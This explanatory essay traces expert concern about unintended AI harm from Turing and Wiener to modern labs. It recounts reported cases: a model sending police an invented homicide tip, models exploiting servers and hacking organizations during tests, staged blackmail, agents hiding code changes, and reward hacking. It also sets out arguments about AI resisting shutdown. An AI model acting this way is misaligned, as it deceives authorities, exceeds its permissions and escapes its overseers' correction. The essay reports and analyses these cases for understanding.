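# Expert concern about the unintended consequences of advanced AI: its history, its range and its weight in policy

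## What the experts are worried about

Since the early 1950s, some leading scientists have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause great unintended harm. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good made early versions of the argument. Other leading scientists have answered that the warnings are mistaken, or that they distract from harm AI already does. The dispute has continued through several generations of the technology, and in 2026 it involves governments as well as researchers.

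The experts are worried about unintended consequences, meaning harm from an AI system that neither its makers nor its users wanted. Misuse, by contrast, is harm that a person causes deliberately, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam letters and the system does as asked. A company can fight misuse by screening its customers or training the model to refuse certain requests, but these measures don't help much when nobody has made a harmful request.

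Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make the same distinction in their own risk assessments. Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, published a pilot risk report on its summer 2025 models that covered only threats arising largely from a model's own actions, leaving out those in which people's harmful intentions play a central part.

Unintended harm varies enormously in size. Lesser examples include a chatbot that flatters its users and a coding model that rigs its program to pass a test. Anthropic excluded both from that report, which was about autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. This differs from an ordinary accident, even a terrible one, because people can still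 respond to an accident. After a plane crash, for example, regulators can ground the fleet while engineers look for the faulty part.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Nobody had asked it to. Anthropic was running the model through an automated test, and the task, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." The company had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, type in personal data, buy things or "submit anything destructive," but it had not ruled out submitting forms.

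One of the random pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the police department's site for open homicide cases, and had a form for people with information. The model filled in the form as a witness might, writing that it had seen "someone matching the description" around a particular street at the time. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty. The model had copied the street from the page, but the page contained no such description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's account.

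Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. The notification email went to a spam folder, for reasons the police have not explained, and no officer read the tip. Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests, in which models attack practice targets by design, and got to lower-risk runs later. It found the tip on September 28. According to the police account in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company shut down the automated test that day but told the department nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable," as 81 days had passed since the tip arrived. Anthropic's note says it told them on October 8.

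Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the case among four kinds of unintended action, all with "minimal real-world impact" so far. The company attributes most of them to "persistence," meaning that a model that cannot complete its task works around the restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) is right to keep the word "most," because persistence explains the Philadelphia case poorly. Nothing was blocking the model there. Anthropic explains the tip differently, saying that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be true, but a detective who opened the email would still have read an invented sighting.

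This was clearly an unintended consequence, but it was nowhere near loss of control, because the company was able to stop the test when it found the fault. It is much harder to say how common such faults are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs a model misbehaved.

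### From a small failure to a grave one

The experts who worry about a connection between an unread email and a catastrophe argue for it in steps, and it is possible to accept the early steps and reject the later ones.

Experts start from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Engineers train a modern model on enormous quantities of text and then reward it for good performance, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody has fully specified or inspected the resulting tendencies. Instructions help, but no list of prohibitions covers everything. For example, Anthropic's list for Haiku had five items, and the model did something that wasn't on it.

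A tendency that does little damage in a weak AI system can do a lot in a more capable one, which has more ways to act on it. Bot Mutiny describes how Haiku filled in a web form. It also describes how the far stronger Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a tool on a university's server, found a flaw in the server's software and ran its own commands there.

Many of the experts who worry about AI expect it to become much more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every such task. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. If this loop ran quickly enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, in which capability would grow so fast that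 people would have little time to find and fix faults. AI might then advance several generations during a ten-week delay like the one in Philadelphia.

Instrumental convergence, the remaining step in the argument, is meant to explain why correction itself could fail. It is the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that manages a power grid and one that designs drugs have unrelated goals, but both get less done if somebody turns them off. A capable enough system with slightly wrong goals could therefore resist correction without malice, because resisting would help it achieve those goals. With a highly capable system, the easy part of the Philadelphia story, where the company finds the fault and ends the test, would no longer be available.

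Some experiments support parts of this. In staged scenarios, researchers at Anthropic found that frontier models took harmful actions, including corporate espionage and blackmail, though no real person was blackmailed. The company's later case studies describe agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code. The researchers offer these as concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats, and the company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

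Sceptics accept that the incidents happened but reject the extrapolation from them. When Anthropic assessed a set of cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real systems, it judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents. To sceptics, that looks like a tool applied too hard to an assigned job, and more behaviour of this kind would not necessarily lead to a system that works to keep itself running, which they consider different in kind.

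The causes can also be mundane. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed the incidents it disclosed that July to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. People know how to fix that sort of mistake. Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, expects more such incidents, but in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* he describes the job as increasingly one of governing what authority agents have and which actions need approval. Banks already limit their staff's authority and require approval for some actions.

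Sceptics can also argue that a more capable model should be better at grasping what people mean. Most adults know without being told not to send the police an invented sighting, and a better model might know it just as reliably. But a model can recognise that an action may do harm and still take it. When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the cybersecurity incidents to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. It had been instructed to carry out a cyberattack, however, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives such instructions.

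Philadelphia is good evidence for the first part of the argument, because a commercial model did something its makers had not intended and they took ten weeks to find out. It is almost no evidence for the last part, about models resisting correction, since Haiku did not resist any attempt to correct it.

### Three claims that need separate support

A person can think concern about AI is reasonable without believing that the risk is high or that a particular policy is right. People tend to conflate these three claims in public arguments about AI.

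Concern is reasonable if the harm would be very large and nobody can presently rule it out. Calling the risk high requires some idea of its probability. Some experts give an extinction risk estimate, or p(doom), which is the chance they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The wording and time span vary a lot, so two people's numbers are often answers to different questions. Showing that a policy is right requires knowing things that have little to do with AI: whether governments could enforce it, what it would cost, and whether developers would move elsewhere.

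In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models," and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. This is an example of expressing concern without claiming that the risk is high, and such concern does not imply a need for any particular law.

Other combinations of risk estimate and policy are just as coherent. Somebody who puts the risk very high may still oppose a halt because only careful developers would obey it. The law could require companies to report incidents, and even a person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely may support that, since reporting takes little effort and incidents such as false police tips are serious enough to justify it. So a minister who hears from a scientist that AI is worrying still doesn't know what the scientist thinks should be done.

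### Who counts as an expert

Expertise usually comes from repeated cases. An engineer who certifies a bridge relies on the record of many earlier bridges, and nobody has a record like that for superintelligence. People still call several groups in this dispute "experts", and those groups know quite different things.

AI researchers know how the systems work and where current methods fail. They can tell whether a safety technique works on today's models, but their training does not cover long-range forecasting or how governments and economies respond to a new technology.

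Company scientists are AI researchers with better access, including to unreleased models and internal transcripts, and that access is how the Philadelphia tip came to light. Their employers also have a great deal of money at stake, which could bias them either way, since playing down danger protects sales and playing it up makes the product sound powerful. Outsiders often cannot check their claims. Rijo notes that in the October disclosures Anthropic was the author, the investigator and the subject. The public version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview risk report has passages blacked out, some for commercial reasons. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the October disclosures but said they underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification."

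Forecasters have measured track records, which the other groups mostly lack. Superforecasters are those whose predictions have been unusually accurate, but their records cover short-term questions. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to questions about the next fifty years, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be verified because nobody would survive to check it.

Scholars of risk, including philosophers, economists and safety engineers, study rare disasters and the institutions meant to prevent them. They know how people misjudge small probabilities and how earlier dangerous technologies came under control, but they rely on others for the technical premises of their arguments.

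Public figures from other sciences, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, have also raised concerns. They usually have no commercial stake and are practised at spotting bad arguments. Their support is a sign that the case for concern persuades able outsiders, but it provides no new information about how the models behave.

### Levels of policy attention

Policy attention is any government response to a possible risk, and it covers a wide range. From the mildest to the most severe:

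1. **Research and monitoring.** The government pays for safety research and keeps its own watch on the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this, and its work turns things up: in 9 of its 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.
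2. **Disclosure.** Companies must report what they find. A rule with a deadline could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the tip and its call to the police. It would have done nothing about the ten weeks before that, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.
3. **Mandatory testing.** Companies must let outsiders examine a model, typically before release. In September 2026 the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and a British member of parliament protested, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Under mandatory testing the company would not have had that choice.
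4. **Power to block or delay.** An agency can hold back a release or a training run until the developer meets some standard. Somebody then has to write the standard, which is difficult when the experts disagree about what a dangerous model looks like.
5. **A general halt.** Nobody may build systems beyond a certain capability, for a fixed period or until some condition holds. This needs agreement between rival states and a way to catch cheats.

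Voluntary pledges rank below even the disclosure level because no one can enforce them. At the White House in September 2026, according to ABC News, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a self-policing agreement that President Trump called "morally binding."

Research costs little and is easy to reverse. A halt is expensive and hard to reverse, so it needs a much stronger case. But strong evidence about a new technology tends to arrive late, so governments face an evidence dilemma. They can act early on thin evidence or wait for stronger evidence that may come too late to use. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. A government that follows it need not wait for proof, but still has to decide which of the five measures to take.

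## 1951 to 2013: the first warnings and the first replies

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, was the guest on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel of academics discussed the week's talk. His talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), was mostly about the common belief that no machine can think for you. At the end he asked what would follow if one could. He supposed that thinking machines would soon surpass people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

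Turing gave almost no argument for that last step, and greater intelligence doesn't by itself put one party in charge of another. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another text from the same year, in which Turing was less sure that machines would take control. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments," but thought that even then people would "feel greatly humbled." Much of the later argument is about whether turning off the power would work.

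### Wiener on purpose and speed

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, described the mechanism that Turing had left out. In an essay he wrote for the New York Times in 1949, which the paper turned down, he warned that machines would do what we ask and not "what we ought to ask them to do," as Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts.

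Wiener published the full argument in *Science* in May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) first disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was IBM's checkers-playing machines. Such a machine scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move. From time to time it paused to review past games, worked out which weights went best with winning, and resumed play with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it.

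Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any such machine eventually, but he worried that they might not do so until after it had finished the job. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch is in the same position if he doesn't know that it's time to use it.

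The argument also depends on a gap between the purpose we state and the one we have, because speed would not matter if the machine were doing what we wanted. Wiener's examples were a factory told to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner with stock nobody will buy, and a machine trained on war games, which wins by the game's scoring but loses the country. He wrote that if we cannot interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want and not "a colorful imitation of it."

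Wiener's bottle factory is a rather weak example, because the owner would be at fault for not checking the warehouse for six months, and people recover from bankruptcy. His war machine is a much better example, because its actions are fast and irreversible, and because nobody would survive enough nuclear wars to train it on them. Neither example requires superintelligence. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time.

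### Does Samuel answer him?

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the company's checkers program, replied in Science that September. A machine "is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also wrote.

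Most of this is true, but very little of it addresses Wiener's main argument. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do, without having a will or malfunctioning. Wiener had even rejected the idea of machine will in a paper from the early 1950s, where he located the danger in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." Samuel (1981), commenting on that paper two decades after the quarrel, quoted the line and called its conclusion "still valid."

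Samuel and Wiener agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Much of their disagreement was about who was to blame, which doesn't change how much harm is done. Samuel disliked "flaying the computer for man's failings," but Wiener blamed people too. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness" in those who use the machines.

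Samuel was right to object to another passage in Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. His example was the clever Greek slaves who, he said, must have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave already has wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have them.

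His slogan about nothing coming out had already been questioned for other reasons. The British statistician I. J. Good thought it had "begun to wear thin" once computers could play checkers and prove theorems. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a program asked to show that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. It found that the triangle was congruent with its own mirror image, a neater proof than its programmers would have thought of. To the objection that machines cannot have motives, Good answered that homing missiles behave as if they had them. A ship's captain can respond to an approaching missile without deciding whether it has motives.

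Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man." He still held this view in 1981, when he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with dangers that had proved largely unjustified. By then, twenty years of useful and harmless computing supported him. That record is decent evidence about machines that store and process records, which was mostly what computers did in those years, but much weaker evidence about learning machines with the power to act, since hardly any existed.

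### Good's intelligence explosion

Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines while working together on German codes at Bletchley Park during the war. By 1959 Good was writing that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

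The version that later writers quote comes from 1965. Its central paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, breaks down as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
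4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not warning against the project. This makes the proviso in the last step more striking. Good did not claim to know how to control the machine but expected it to explain how, which helps only if it is already well enough behaved to answer honestly. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote the paragraph often cut the proviso. Even MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends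 the quotation just before it, although the institute exists to work on the control problem.

Critics mostly dispute the move from the third step to the fourth. Even if the machine can design a better one, an explosion follows only if each gain in ability makes the next gain easier. Later gains might instead be harder, because the easy improvements come first.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, and that the first improvement takes two years. If each further improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 13.5. The intervals keep shrinking, and any number of generations would fit into eight years. If each improvement instead needs three times as much work, the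 second takes three years and the third four and a half, so progress keeps slowing even though the machines are designing their own successors. The two cases differ only in how fast the work grows, which nobody had measured in 1965.

In a note to his 1962 essay, Good wondered whether a brain beyond a certain size might become impossible to organize, as firms and countries can, though he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He also guessed at a date, 1978, but in 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong. That doesn't refute his reasoning, but it suggests that even brilliant people can be poor at predicting when this technology will arrive.

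Good changed his mind about the outcome. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote in the third person that "survival" in his old opening sentence should probably read "extinction." He thought that because of international competition, nobody would be able to stop the machines from taking over, and wrote that "he thinks we are lemmings." His reason was political, and the note mentions no new result in computing.

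### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a much larger audience in April 2000. His alarm dated from a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people and looked forward to it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He warned that these technologies could copy themselves, so one mistake could multiply, and that small groups could get hold of them. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

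Joy's essay does not separate accidents from deliberate abuse, and AI is only part of one of its three subjects, so it adds little to what Wiener and Good had said about how a machine might go wrong. Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and that society should respond with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He remarked that the warnings were not entirely new and had drawn attention because of Joy's credibility. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, thought that humanity would most likely "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes." Neither man said the danger was imaginary. Kurzweil objected to giving up the research, and a reader could share all of Joy's fears and still agree with Kurzweil on that.

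### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro returned to the off switch in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." This claim is now known as instrumental convergence. He gave a ten-minute version at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. His example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

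Such a robot would want to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. It would also want to make its preferences consistent. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for tickets and end up where he started. An agent that removes all such loops acts as if it had a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. The robot would then protect that function, since a future self with different goals would play less chess. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. And it would gather energy, matter and computing power without caring whom it hurt, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

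None of this requires a machine to have a will, which Samuel said machines lack. In his terms, staying switched on is a subsidiary intention that follows from the instruction to play chess, whether or not the programmer thought of it.

A good objection came ten years later in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), published on a Utrecht University website. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches through positions on a board. Stopping someone from unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so the program will never consider it, however much computing power it has.

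That is true of chess programs, but Omohundro was describing a system that chooses its actions in the world by predicting their effects, and a robot of that kind can represent its own power switch. The question is then whether anyone will build systems with so wide a search space, and in 2008 almost nobody had. The model that filled in the Philadelphia police form was choosing among actions on the open web, a much wider range than chess allows, though this is still far from planning for its own survival.

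Omohundro's wording, that these tendencies are present unless somebody counteracts them, leaves room for the milder conclusion that they are a design problem engineers can solve. He doubted that barriers to self-improvement would work, because he expected a capable system to look for ways around them, but he thought careful design could produce good behaviour. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that he had hoped audiences would reach much the same conclusion and get to work, but some people stood up and screamed at him instead.

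### The first institutes

By then a few people were working on the problem full time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He first meant to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He then concluded that it would be benevolent only if somebody worked out how to make it so, and he turned the institute to that problem, which he called "Friendly AI." In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

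Bostrom's main contribution before his 2014 book was to make the argument more exact. In 2003 he described a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips and that turned the Earth into paperclips and the means of making them. In 2012 he restated Omohundro's drives as a thesis about instrumental goals and added a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second thesis matters because it counters the hope that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to see that paperclips are not worth it.

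Another natural hope is to confine the machine and give it no internet connection. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI replied that people would then have to outwit a machine more ingenious than they are. They favoured giving the machine humane values from the start, which they called challenging but possibly feasible.

Yudkowsky also defended Good's weak premise in a long 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might take one system from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less, and he pointed out how much human brains achieve with a design not very different from a chimpanzee's. Hanson replied that progress in most fields comes from many small improvements that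 spread between competitors, so no single project would leave the rest of the world behind. They argued from evolution and economic history because neither had data on machines that improve machines.

### The AAAI panel

Mainstream AI researchers gave their own view in 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the panel's three groups, which covered near-term questions, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. The participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, following the model of the 1975 meeting there where biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA.

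The list of 25 participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes prominent figures in AI such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich and Margaret Boden, but not Omohundro, Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, and that the group suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The participants also "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences," according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). They did see value in more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is the least demanding kind of policy attention and the kind that follows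 most obviously from Wiener's argument.

The panel's members knew best what AI could do in 2009, and they were right that no existing system was close to designing its own successor. But the interim report gave little of the reasoning behind its conclusions, so an outsider could not tell whether the panel had found a flaw in Good's argument or simply thought his scenario remote. Selman's later account in *Intelligence Explosion* suggests the latter. He recalls a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped." That criticism concerns the source and tone of the warnings and does not address the premises of Good's argument.

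### Where the concern stood in 2013

The panel's reaction is easier to understand given who was still making the case. Turing, Wiener and Good were dead. Joy had made his name in computer systems, Bostrom was a philosopher, and Yudkowsky had no degree. Their warnings were also not fully independent. Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war, Joy became alarmed after talking to Kurzweil, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom both built on Good's ideas.

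The subject was not taboo, and the third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave it a few pages and cited both Omohundro and Yudkowsky. But there were very few laboratories where a student could work on the problem, and no machine on which to test the claims. In 2013, most AI researchers did not fear losing control of their creations.

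## 2014 to 2022: the concern enters AI research

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought an argument from a few small institutes to a large public. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recounts two of his simplified scenarios. One is the paperclip factory. In the other, people give an AI the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the Solar System, including those people, into computing hardware.

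This is a better example than the paperclips because a question in pure mathematics seems harmless. The mathematicians asked for an answer, but they also wanted to stay alive, which is the same gap Wiener described between the purpose we state and the one we have.

### Warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates

In May 2014, the film *Transcendence* prompted Stephen Hawking to write an article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks." They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and cited Good on machines that improve their own design.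 In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI would depend on who controlled it, but in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all."

They imagined aliens sending a message that they would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. The comparison is effective but assumes too much, since the aliens have said when they will arrive, while AI researchers disagreed about whether superintelligence would come at all. They also made the more modest, practical complaint that almost nobody outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

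Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, went further in October 2014. He told an audience at MIT that, if he had to guess, our biggest existential threat was probably AI, and that "we're summoning the demon." CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes the remarks in full. Unlike the article in The Independent, they include a call for regulation. Musk was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, maybe national and international, to stop people doing something very foolish.

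Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" in reply to a question on Reddit on 28 January 2015, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and to become a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned, but he proposed no policy.

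Newspapers tended to group these names together, though only Hawking and his co-authors had offered an argument. Musk gave a guess and Gates gave a rough order of events. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 AAAI panel, worked at Gates's own company, Microsoft, and did not share his concern. A few days earlier, Horvitz had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

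### A letter that sceptics could sign

Horvitz had nevertheless just signed a public letter about making AI safe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization that Tegmark headed, had gathered researchers in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 and published the letter on 12 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. Its signatories recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down, and they proposed no law.

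The letter's strongest term for the danger is "potential pitfalls," and it does not mention superintelligence or extinction. An attached twelve-page document covers the harder questions: how to check that a system meets its specification, whether the specification was the right one, how to keep the system secure, and how people could correct it if they had made a mistake. Near the end, the document raises the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence as a subject for study.

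Tegmark had circulated the text to find common ground between people who thought superintelligent AI a grave risk and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning the field. Etzioni signed, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Several members of the 2009 panel, among them Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Mitchell and Boden, also signed, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, who had not taken part in the panel. Sceptics could sign without changing their position because the text called for research, which is the mildest form of policy attention and which the panel had already favoured to some extent.

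For the same reason, the thousands of signatures are poor evidence of what the signatories feared. Many journalists still read them as a warning of doom. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* criticized CNET and the BBC for running stories without quoting any of the researchers behind the letter. Musk, by contrast, responded to the letter's recommendations, and within days he gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

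### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, another member of the 2009 panel, was by then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said that working to stop AI from becoming evil would be like "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." He said that in hundreds of years people might have colonized Mars and might be dying of pollution there, which would then be a pressing problem, but that nobody could work on it productively now.

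Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was so distant. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people. He concluded that people learn very differently and that AI would need significantly different algorithms. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* (2016), he added that nearly all the value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that labelled data is scarce. He also thought fear of AI was leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses.

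Ng spoke of AI becoming evil or sentient, but the argument from Wiener to Bostrom requires neither. His complaint about resources was also weak in 2016, since he gave no figures and there was very little of the research he objected to. His comparison with overpopulation on Mars is a more serious objection. If nobody knows how a future system will work, safety research on it may well be wasted. But overpopulation builds up over generations while everyone can see it happening, and Good had argued that machine intelligence might not develop that way.

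Ng's time scale is the weakest part of his argument. In the same written answer, he hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data and said nobody could predict when one would come. That is hard to reconcile with confidence that the problem was centuries away. Large language models have since learned mostly from unlabelled text, which removes one of his two obstacles. The other remains, because these models still need far more text than a child does.

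Etzioni objected that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy," in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). That post pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and listed researchers who were unworried. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of researchers who were worried, but questioned whether competing lists of prominent people gave a good picture of the dispute. That doubt was justified, because a list of names doesn't explain why the people on it hold their views.

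### The cleaning robot

Ng had said he did not know how to work productively on the problem. In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave a practical answer. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. They left superintelligence aside on purpose. Extreme scenarios were unnecessary, they thought, and could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office, and they used it to illustrate five problems:

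- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way past it.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for a tidy office by switching off its own vision, so that it finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
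- Distributional shift: the robot takes habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

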